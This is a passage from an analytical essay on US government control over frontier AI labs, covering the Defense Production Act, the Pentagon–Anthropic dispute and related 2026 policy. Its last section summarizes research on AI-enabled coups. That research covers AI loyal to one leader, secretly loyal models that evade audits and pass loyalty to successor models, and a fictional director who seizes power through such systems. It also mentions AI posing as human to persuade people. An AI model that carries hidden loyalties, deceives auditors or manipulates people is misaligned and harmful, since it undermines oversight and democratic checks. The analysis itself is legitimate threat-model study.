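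The act also lets the president demand information from companies, which was the legal basis for Biden's 2023 reporting rule on large training runs. With government approval, competitors can also make "voluntary agreements" under the act. Rival labs that pooled their research would normally risk an antitrust case, but companies carrying out an approved agreement have a defense if the attorney general has found that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump authorized the defense secretary to use the voluntary-agreements section for munitions, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A Pentagon official said the government sometimes needs all the companies together to solve a supply problem. The labs' "voluntary" merger in Aschenbrenner's forecast could start in much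 the same way, with the attorney general deciding how far it could go.

Most of the act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and has let it lapse at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. It was next due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved that date to December 11, and the stopgap funding law that Trump signed in early September extended the government's "defense production" authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The powers will lapse again after December 11 unless Congress renews them.

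A lapse of the Act would inconvenience the government but would not be disastrous. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to ordinary ones. Existing rated contracts stay in force, and agencies can arguably keep placing rated orders under some of them. A few sections, including the one on voluntary agreements, never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

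The House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and limit Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would restrain the president only modestly, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and do so often. He would at least have to make a public declaration before compelling an AI company to act. By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

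Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Presidents have indeed used it for purposes as varied as vaccines, clean energy, minerals and natural gas. But the act is weaker than it was in 1950, because Congress let the government's power to requisition private property under it expire in 1953. Ackerman's hope of confiscating AI companies under the act relies on that expired power.

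### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The first serious attempt to use the act against a frontier lab came in February 2026. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and Claude, its AI model, was the first authorized on classified networks (Dubach 2026, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, without the company's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

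Officials said they had no plans to do either thing Anthropic prohibited, but they objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Anthropic replied that current AI systems were too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own. It also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone's life from scattered data that the government is allowed to buy. The military can't easily plan operations that a contractor might veto, but "lawful" is a weak limit when the law predates the capability and the executive branch is usually the first to interpret it.

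On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the evening of February 27 to accept the department's demands. If he refused, the department would either use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Amodei refused and said the threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

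A compelled contract would have raised the question, which no court has answered, of whether the government can use a priority rating to change a product or its terms of sale. A priority rating ordinarily gets a customer's order filled sooner, but the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted it on different terms. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were part of its regular terms of sale, and that a version of Claude retrained to drop its objections was a product it did not supply. The government could have answered that it was asking for the same product under a contract without those limits. If the government had won that argument even for a retrained model, the Defense Department could have ordered a company to change how its model responds to instructions, which would have given it a say over the model's obedience as well as its use.

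When the deadline came, the government carried out the other threat. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard, though Altman said the contract reflected similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the ban and the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

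The confrontation ended in a broken contract and litigation, without a compelled sale. Anthropic kept its rules but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon gained more freedom over use by switching suppliers, which required no special legal power but depended on there being another supplier of roughly equal quality. A government that had merged the labs would have no other supplier, so a similar dispute would be more likely to end in compulsion.

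### Seizure, and what it would cost

President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, when a strike was about to stop production during the Korean War. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take them over, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

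Lawyers now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes. A president who seized a frontier lab today would face a similar argument, since Congress let the requisition power lapse a year after the steel case.

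A president who wanted to take over an AI company could cite one statute. A section of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for manufactured goods and materials. It is unclear whether it covers a trained model, or a company that is willing to supply the model but objects to a particular use of it.

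*Youngstown* is a serious obstacle only for a president acting without Congress. Congress could authorize a takeover in a few days if it were frightened enough, and the president would then be in Jackson's strongest category. This makes plausible the guesses Patel heard in Washington that legal barriers to nationalization would give way once superintelligence was at stake.

Seizing a frontier AI lab could be harder to reverse than seizing the steel mills was. The government returned the mills to their owners in less than two months, largely unchanged. If it held a lab for two months, it could copy the weights and the training methods. A court could order the government to return the company and destroy the copies, but it would be hard to verify that the copies had been destroyed.

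Even when a seizure is authorized, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use, which usually means what a willing buyer would have paid. In 1984 the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that trade secrets can count as property, so the duty probably extends to model weights and methods as well as buildings. Investors value the leading labs at hundreds of billions of dollars each. But the duty to pay doesn't necessarily prevent a takeover. Owners can normally sue for compensation afterwards, and a court that expects them to receive it will usually let an authorized taking proceed.

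The compensation rule gives officials a reason to prefer control without ownership. Buying a lab would be very expensive, while forbidding it to release a model usually requires no compensation, because courts treat only fairly extreme regulation as a taking. Ackerman wants to give the owners nothing, which would require a constitutional amendment or a device, such as a tax, that courts did not regard as a taking.

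### Review before release, and the Fable 5 restriction

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites AI companies to let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch. Companies may decline. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order, with a 90-day window, on May 21. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks called to say the order would slow American labs in the race with China.

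An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't impose a duty on companies unless a statute supports it. No statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, so compliance with the order probably had to be voluntary, at least in the form Trump wanted. Formally, the order changed none of the five control decisions. The government may inspect a model if the developer agrees, and the developer still decides when to release it. The story of the cancelled ceremony suggests that in May a few executives had more influence over the inspection rules than the officials who would carry out the inspections.

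The same month, US officials restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a suspected flaw in its safeguards. The Cairo Review reported a warning from Amazon that may have prompted the restriction, but the government made the decision.

The legal authority used was apparently export control, since Cato reported that Emil Michael later talked about using it *again* on a company that does not "cooperate". Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners inside the United States. It can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a general rule. An AI company that can't reliably tell its foreign users from its American ones may have to cut off everybody.

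Congress also exempted most decisions under that law from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. When the government seized steel mills in 1952, their owners were before a judge within days. A company would find it much harder to challenge a licensing letter, although it could still argue that the government had violated the Constitution. A small number of officials can stop the release of a particular AI model quickly and largely out of public view, and courts have little power to review whether their technical judgment was sound.

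They may have been right about Fable 5. A fast response is valuable when a model's safeguards fail, and a developer that has just launched a product is not a neutral judge of how serious the failure is. But the same letter could be used just as easily against a company that had annoyed the White House, and Michael's word "cooperate" covers both cases. The letter also makes submitting a model less voluntary, because a developer that declines the June 2 review now has to wonder what will happen after the launch.

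For a few weeks in the summer, the executive branch controlled a decision that had been Anthropic's to make. It had no permanent authority to license models. In November, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training and releases, which would require a new law. Such a law could improve on the situation in June if it specified the grounds for blocking a model and who could hear an appeal.

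### Military use

Trump signed a second directive on June 5, covering AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Buntz describes it as a framework for getting the most advanced, secure and reliable AI systems to military and intelligence staff while ensuring "their responsible use."

The president needs little help from Congress to direct the military's use of AI. As commander in chief, he can order the armed forces to adopt a technology, and he and the defense secretary can set the rules for using it, within the law and the budget. For example, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a later secretary could rewrite it.

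The June directive therefore let the chain of command decide what "responsible use" means. Four months earlier, Anthropic had tried to define part of the term in a contract that the government could not change alone. Neither arrangement gave Congress or the courts much of a role. Such a directive still can't force a company to sell anything, so the labs keep some influence as long as the Pentagon needs their newest models and the people who maintain them.

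### Government shares and the stock levy

On the day he signed the military directive, Trump told reporters that his administration would consider a plan for AI companies to give the public some of their shares. He called it "a partnership with the American public." Reuters, citing the news site NOTUS, reported that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government buying shares. OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake of this kind.

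The government can acquire shares by agreement if a company wants something in return. In 2025 it acquired about a tenth of Intel, mostly by converting grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The same year, the Defense Department used the Defense Production Act's financing powers to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare earths mining company. The House bill to renew the act would limit such investments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department has requested about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding for 2027, mostly for areas such as chemicals, minerals and missiles. The full amount would buy only a few percent of a leading AI lab at 2026 prices.

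Even a small stake can give someone a great deal of power. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the administration approved the deal on the condition that the government receive a golden share, with vetoes over decisions such as closing plants and moving the headquarters. Trump or someone he designates holds those vetoes while he is in office. If a frontier lab issued a share on similar terms, one person would hold similar vetoes over the company.

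Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory version. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies (Buntz names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI). The method of payment would affect how much control the government gained. If a company issued new shares equal to half its existing shares, the government would own a third of the company. For the government to own half, the company would have to issue as many new shares as already existed. In either case, the government would probably be the largest single shareholder.

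Congress has broad power to tax, but owners would certainly argue that such a levy was really a taking of their property. Sanders would first need a majority in both chambers and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Trump's support is less far-fetched than it would once have been. When asked about the overlap between the two plans, he said that his voters' economic views and Sanders's "aren't that far apart."

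Kalash argues that the companies might welcome a small public stake. A holding of 1, 2 or 5 percent would cost them less than the antitrust cases or harsh regulation that an angry public might otherwise demand, and OpenAI has itself proposed a public wealth fund. India's government could reportedly take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in exchange for public computing power. Kalash counts such stakes, along with subsidies and procurement, as a form of nationalization that has already begun. That is fair as a description of financial ties, but a passive 5 percent holding gives the public no say in what a model does. By late 2026 none of the talks had given the US government a known stake in a frontier lab, so it had gained no control over the labs' decisions this way.

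### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House calls an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump described the accord as "morally binding," but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court as a contract.

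The main change on paper is that an outside auditor would inspect things that outsiders now see only by invitation. How much changes in practice will depend on who hires the auditor and who reads the report. Auditors tend to be lenient with companies that choose, pay and can replace them, as the accounting scandals of the early 2000s showed. Anthropic's signing is still notable because it came seven months after Hegseth had called the company a risk to the supply chain.

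Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had handled much of the dispute with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

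Trump's Super Intelligence Force has a narrower mandate than its name suggests. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump did not say what powers it would have, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes its job as coordination rather than regulation. The force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government. It will also review how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and other failures, and how they could respond better under their existing authority. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explains that an executive order of September 29 told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in much of their official writing, so the force deals with ordinary AI too.

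A coordinating body can be influential without powers of its own if its leaders hold powers through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies and sue them for deceiving the public. It has often treated a broken public promise as deception, so it might conceivably be able to enforce parts of an accord that has no legal force by itself. Michael has influence over what the Pentagon buys, and Clayton oversees the agencies that would know first if China had stolen a model. They can now agree on a position before any of them speaks to a company, and a company that disappoints one of them may face pressure from the others. This gives the White House more influence without any new law.

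Clayton has said little about how he would use this position. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expects oversight to evolve through discussion, as it did when the financial industry developed risk models with its regulators, and that "the risk of not being first is high." These remarks make a takeover look unlikely under his leadership, and strict regulation not much more likely. But Aschenbrenner would have predicted someone much like him, an intelligence chief whose stated priority is to stay ahead of foreign adversaries.

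In the clearest later step, the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated October 13 and made public on November 5. The task force is meant to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to be the main point of contact with Clayton's force. It includes the FBI and the antitrust and national security divisions, and its chairs are two senior officials under Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

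Under the memo, prosecutors should notify the task force, at its request, when they seek to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they bring charges or settle. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* finds no separate approval requirement, but predicts that the procedure will slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to argue their case. Two political appointees can therefore learn that an AI company may face investigation or charges before a court or the public does. If they pass this information to Clayton's force, the officials who want the companies' cooperation will also know which company most needs a favor. Nothing yet suggests that anyone has used the arrangement this way.

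Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the newly elected Democratic majorities will investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. From January 2027, congressional committees with reason to be suspicious will be able to subpoena both the companies and the administration, which could do more for inspection than the accord.

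### Altman's remarks and the people who object

In March 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, the company's head, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project." He added that he didn't know, and that it didn't look very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism.

Not much should be read into this, because Altman was not asking the government to buy OpenAI. The journalist Casey Newton thought he plainly did not want nationalization, at least for now, and suggested that an agreement with the Pentagon might relieve the pressure on the whole industry. Altman did not say who would run a national project. A chief executive could lose his job in one, or he could run it with the state's money and without competitors. OpenAI would have a good claim to lead such a project.

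Other executives spoke of nationalization as a punishment. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense contractor Palantir, said that if Silicon Valley threatened everyone's white-collar job and also refused to help the military, nationalization would follow. Musk called this a good point. The advice suits Karp's business, since Palantir sells software to the military, but he describes the political mechanism well enough. Newton's co-host, Kevin Roose, worried that the Anthropic dispute was "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

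Opponents of state control have several objections. Thierer argues that companies would start working for politicians instead of customers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that foreign buyers would treat a company partly owned by the US government much as Americans treat Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and would buy from somebody else. The AI entrepreneur Simon Mattias Koser likewise expects European companies and governments to turn to Mistral, a French lab, as AI becomes a matter of national security.

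Marcus's objection has some force even without any public shareholding. Foreign customers saw Washington restrict Fable 5, so they already know that an American official can interrupt their service. The objection also matters for accountability. Customers who can leave are a check on a company, and if the government drives the foreign ones away, it accounts for a larger share of the company's remaining business. The objection is weaker against a superintelligence project, because a government that expected to gain a decisive military advantage would not give it up to protect sales in Europe.

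Altman and his opponents are partly talking about different things. He was thinking about who should build AGI if it is as dangerous and valuable as he believes, Marcus and Koser about an industry that sells a product. The administration has so far acted on both views, asking the companies to lead the world commercially and to do what the Pentagon wants.

### How Aschenbrenner's political forecasts are doing

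Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts in "Situational Awareness" against events up to May 21, 2026. He found that most of the forecasts about technology, electricity and data centers had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had not happened or had reversed. His assessment is useful but stops just before the orders, restrictions and appointments of that summer and autumn. He also tests for "full nationalisation", which is stricter than what Aschenbrenner predicted. A joint venture or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing would also have fulfilled Aschenbrenner's prediction.

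The table brings the score up to late 2026.

| Forecast | Aschenbrenner's date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington grows alarmed about AGI | 2026 or 2027 | Partly: review order, Fable 5 restriction, accord and task forces, alongside continued resistance to regulation |
| Government AGI project begins | Late 2026 to 2028 | No project yet; the period has just opened |
| Leading labs merge or form a joint venture under the government | With the project | No; the labs still compete |
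| Congress provides trillions of dollars | With the project | No |
| Core researchers move to a secure government site | With the project | No |
| Democratic allies form a coalition | With the project | No; Washington has preferred separate bilateral deals |
| Intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | 2028 or 2029, then by 2030 | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's expectations about security have fared worst. He wanted the United States to guard its lead over China closely, and asked rhetorically whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, the administration scrapped the previous administration's rules on global AI chip exports. In November it authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some powerful chips to China if the US government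 received 25 percent of the revenue. These decisions suggest that the administration regards chips as a source of income and diplomatic influence. It probably would not have allowed sales to China if it believed the two countries were in a race for survival.

Some developments resemble Aschenbrenner's forecast but are weak evidence for it. The executive order that created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project and put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science, but it left the frontier labs alone. Stargate, the $500 billion data center plan that Trump announced in January 2025, belongs to OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. Dubach regards it as a public-private partnership presented as a commercial venture. That reading seems too favorable to Aschenbrenner's forecast, since the companies pay for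 the computers and decide what to run on them.

The weaker claim, that the government would not stay out, looks better supported than it did in May. Within a few months of Dubach's cutoff, officials had interrupted the release of a frontier model, and an intelligence chief was coordinating AI policy from a post that answers to the president. These are signs of growing involvement, but they are poor evidence for a merger, because each is compatible with having six competing companies. The Pentagon benefited from that competition in February.

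The sequence also differs from the one Aschenbrenner described. He expected a shock, followed by a project with a recognizable chain of command. So far, separate powers over release, purchasing and prosecution have emerged instead, held by officials who mostly answer to the president, while the companies still decide what to train. The rest of his prediction has until the end of 2028 to come true. The first firm evidence for it would probably be a budget request for a government training cluster, or a voluntary agreement that allowed the leading labs to pool their researchers.

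## How could a few people inside a national project seize power?

If the leading labs pooled their researchers under the government, whoever ran the merged project could use its AI against the government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group in which AI does what once needed many human supporters. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and robots that can replace soldiers. Nobody has built all of this yet.

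### Why coups have needed many people

There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In a military coup, officers use their troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a head of state weakens the courts, the legislature and other limits on his power until none of them can stop him. Mature democracies almost never suffer military coups, but they are more vulnerable to executive coups. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 AXRP interview, Davidson gives Venezuela, once a fairly healthy democracy, as the best example of the full process.

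Military plotters rarely command most of the army. Davidson relies here on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that plotters mainly need to convince each officer that the others have already accepted the new government. Officers don't want to fight their own colleagues, so even those who dislike the coup tend to keep quiet, and their silence makes the coup look successful. This is why plotters seize radio stations, and why a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power.

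Plotters still need those battalions, however, and a functioning country afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular it had to hand power back. A president who extends his power step by step needs even more helpers, including officials to carry out doubtful orders and supporters who believe his reasons for them. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI able to do their jobs would remove this check, unless its developers built a replacement check into the AI.

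Davidson thinks a plotter might need only 10 percent of the AI systems on their side if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A rule that military robots should do nothing in such a crisis would therefore favor whoever moved first, even though it sounds cautious.

### Singular loyalty

AI systems have singular loyalty if their developers openly build them to obey one leader instead of the law or an institution. These systems could enable a coup only if they were good enough to replace people who might refuse to take part, the government deployed them widely, and the leader had enough authority to insist that they put his orders first.

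An American president already has much of that authority as commander in chief. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that today's military AI only follows instructions, and that its human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. If armies keep designing AI this way after they replace the operators, nobody will have that responsibility. In one of their scenarios, robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which to obey when the two conflict, and the army deploys them anyway because it fears a rival power. In another, a popular president installs AI systems throughout the executive branch that put his directives first. Some officials resign in protest, and the courts let him continue.

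Davidson thinks a robot army that simply obeyed the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, which was meant to limit presidential control of the military. But the framers did not foresee robot armies, and Davidson is not confident that the text forbids one. The Pentagon's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose leaves a similar gap, because human officers now make many of the decisions about what is lawful.

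There is strong technical evidence that AI could be made loyal to one person ("singular loyalty"), because this requires little beyond what developers already do. They train models to put some people's instructions ahead of others', and a president's could be put first. But no AI can yet replace a battalion or a ministry, and no government is yet willing to deploy such an AI that is loyal to one person.

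A president could benefit from loyal AI well before robot soldiers exist. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI staff, a president could watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also compare taxes on AI projects to oil revenue, which tends to make governments less accountable to their citizens.

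### Secret loyalty

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as secretly loyal if someone has intentionally made it advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. The plotter needs access to the model's training, a way to get it past testing, and a customer, such as the military, that later relies on the model or its successors. Secret loyalty suits people who have no lawful claim to the army's obedience, such as the head of an AI company, because they can't ask for it openly as a president usually can.

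There is already some evidence that secret loyalties are possible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that people can already train simple versions into models with public weights, and that these escape black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. It also reports that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a company can release a model that defers to one person, though it doesn't prove that anyone planned the behavior, which also falls far short of helping with a coup.

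Kwon and colleagues classify AI models' secret loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how freely the model chooses what to do. In the simplest kind, the model performs one fixed action in response to one trigger. At the other extreme, it constantly assesses its situation and uses its own judgment about how to help whoever it is loyal to. A coup would probably require something close to that extreme, because a political plot can take years and depends on events nobody can predict.

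Automated AI research could make it easier to create AI systems that are loyal to a few people. An executive could have AI systems do work that now needs many engineers, so fewer people would see how the project trained its models. One generation of models could then pass the loyalty on to the next until it reached the systems that the military uses, and an audit when the military buys those systems might come too late.

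Davidson also sees serious obstacles. He told AXRP that a secret loyalty would be very hard to get away with in 2025, because AI systems were unreliable and employees or outside testers might notice. Even years later, someone could uncover the plot by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. A military would use hundreds of different AI systems, and contractors and security officers would review them. Davidson thinks such a plot might prove too difficult even for a company with very advanced AI.

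### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. It requires a large capability gap between the leading project and everyone else, and a small group within that project must control its best systems. A government merger could create the gap at once by removing the leading project's competitors. The small group could form for respectable reasons. For example, managers might restrict a dangerous capability but exempt themselves, or AI might take over the work of researchers who used to need access.

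Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that employees can use versions with few safeguards. A few months' head start would matter much more during an intelligence explosion, when the project's private systems might be years ahead of anything its overseers could use.

It is less clear what a plotter could do with the access. The obvious uses are political strategy, persuasion, legal analysis and hacking. Davidson cites a University of Zurich experiment in which AI posted on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions, and scored near the top of the human range for persuasiveness. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, understood that the researchers would not publish the study because posing as human broke the forum's rules. Davidson expected AI to improve at strategic planning later than at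 coding, because developers can check automatically whether a program works but have to wait to see how a political plan turns out.

Davidson thinks a president could stage a coup with singular loyalty alone, but he is unsure whether exclusive access would be enough without one of the other two conditions. Exclusive access would most likely be used to obtain those conditions. *AI-Enabled Coups* includes a fictional story about a US government project called Prometheus, whose director, Nathan Reeves, replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, he has those systems make all their successors secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect the secret loyalty, and the armed forces deploy the successors. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves takes power. The story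 shows that a coup could result from a director's sincere belief that he is more responsible than the officials above him.

### What each role would control

The table applies this analysis to four positions in a national project.

| Role | What the role would control | Existing check | After automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Appointments, military orders, access to the best AI | Congress, courts, elections, and officials or soldiers who refuse | Formal powers remain; refusal survives only if the AI puts the law first |
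| Defense official or general | Which AI the military buys and whose orders it takes | Civilian superiors, military law, subordinates | Superiors remain; subordinates count only if they still command the machines |
| Company executive | Training, computing power, use inside the project | Board, government supervisors, staff who can quit or talk | Board and supervisors remain but may understand less; staff lose their leverage |
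| Senior technical staff | The model's final behavior, its tests and the records | Review by colleagues, security rules, managers | Weak if one person can direct AI through every stage |

Davidson observes that a president could act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step, while an executive with a secretly loyal model would always risk discovery. Congress and the courts would keep their formal powers, but they depend on other people to carry out their decisions. The steel companies got their mills back in 1952 because Truman and his officials obeyed the Supreme Court. If AI systems that put the president's directives first had been running the mills, compliance with the ruling would have depended on Truman alone. Elections might be a stronger check because the states run them, as long as the states' own systems do not follow the president's orders.

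A general who wanted to seize power today would need subordinates willing to break the law. Davidson says American military personnel are strongly opposed to doing so, and that Trump met resistance when he sought the military's help against protests. In an automated force, Davidson thinks the officials who buy the AI and specify whose orders it follows would be better placed to corrupt it than commanders in the field. The need for willing subordinates could survive automation if many officers each kept command of a small group of machines, because a plotter would have to win them over one by one. But a single command center would be faster, and an army that feared losing a war might prefer it.

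Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup against the government it supplied. He says this is because soldiers operate the weapons and governments buy from several manufacturers. An AI company might build machines that need no soldiers, and a national project might be the government's only supplier. Officials would probably supervise the project's chief executive more closely than a company board does. But they would rely largely on the chief executive for information about the project, as General Groves's superiors relied on his reports about the Manhattan Project.

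The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) ranks senior executives and technical leads among the most worrying people because they have direct access to training, can get around security and monitoring, and will be among the last people AI replaces. Davidson thinks technical staff who shape a model's final behavior would be better placed than those who test it, and that a group containing both would be the most dangerous. Keeping the two teams separate is therefore a check, but a project could lose it by letting one engineer direct AI systems that both build and test the model. The last few engineers would also be the only people who understood the work well enough to notice a plot by their superiors, so dismissing them would not make the project safer.

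### Would anyone be left to refuse?

People usually warn that if a government seized an AI lab, the researchers would resign and the government could not run it. In June 2026, Andrew Curran, who writes about AI online, argued that governments would soon be able to run seized labs without their staff. The machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch replied that nobody would then be left to object.

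Curran was describing the near future. In 2026 the labs still needed experienced researchers for some work, and data centers need electricians and technicians as well as programmers. But Kirsch's point doesn't depend on the staff disappearing completely, because the chance that somebody objects can fall a long way while the project still employs people.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of *n* insiders, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is about 99.8 percent with 300 insiders, 33 percent with 20, and 10 percent with five. The 2 percent figure is invented for illustration, but for any small probability, the chance that someone refuses or reports the order falls steeply as the group shrinks.

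Leaders also choose who stays, so the table includes a case in which they pick people for loyalty and each person has only a 0.2 percent chance of objecting. In the last column, the insiders influence one another. There is a 10 percent chance that the order troubles the whole group, in which case each member has a 20 percent chance of objecting. Otherwise nobody objects, so each person's average chance of objecting is still 2 percent.

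| Insiders | Independent, 2% each | Chosen for loyalty, 0.2% each | Influenced by one another, 2% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99.8% | 45% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% | 7% |

A plotter who still needs 300 people cannot protect himself just by choosing loyal ones. For them to be as safe for him as five ordinary insiders, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 3,000 instead of 2 percent, and it is hard to see how he could find 300 people like that. Finding five is much easier, especially if he can choose them from the 300. Automation therefore reduces the number of people he needs and lets him keep the most loyal.

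The last column shows why a large number of insiders isn't a reliable safeguard. If everyone follows the same director, or security staff have already removed the people most likely to complain, 300 insiders may protect the country little better than five. An objection also has to reach someone who can act on it, and Szilard's petition against using the atomic bomb almost certainly never did.

Using more AI systems would not make up for the missing insiders. A million copies of one model have had the same training, so as a check they are closer to one insider than to a million. They could be a better check than 300 people if that training makes them reliably refuse unlawful orders, but otherwise adding copies doesn't help.

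### Is the AI reliable enough, and would others react?

Relying on AI that makes mistakes is very risky for a plotter. Davidson accepts this for present systems, and he, Finnveden and Hadshar say that all three of their conditions require AI far more advanced than 2025 systems. Unreliability protects better against secret loyalty, where one slip can reveal the plot, than against singular loyalty, because a president whose robots sometimes misunderstood him could openly order repairs. A war or the threat of one could also persuade a government to deploy systems it knew were not ready.

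The armed forces and the courts would also resist. Davidson told AXRP that "the military isn't stupid" and already guards against foreign spies who might tamper with its systems. As long as most soldiers are human, they will still have the loyalties that have prevented military coups in mature democracies.

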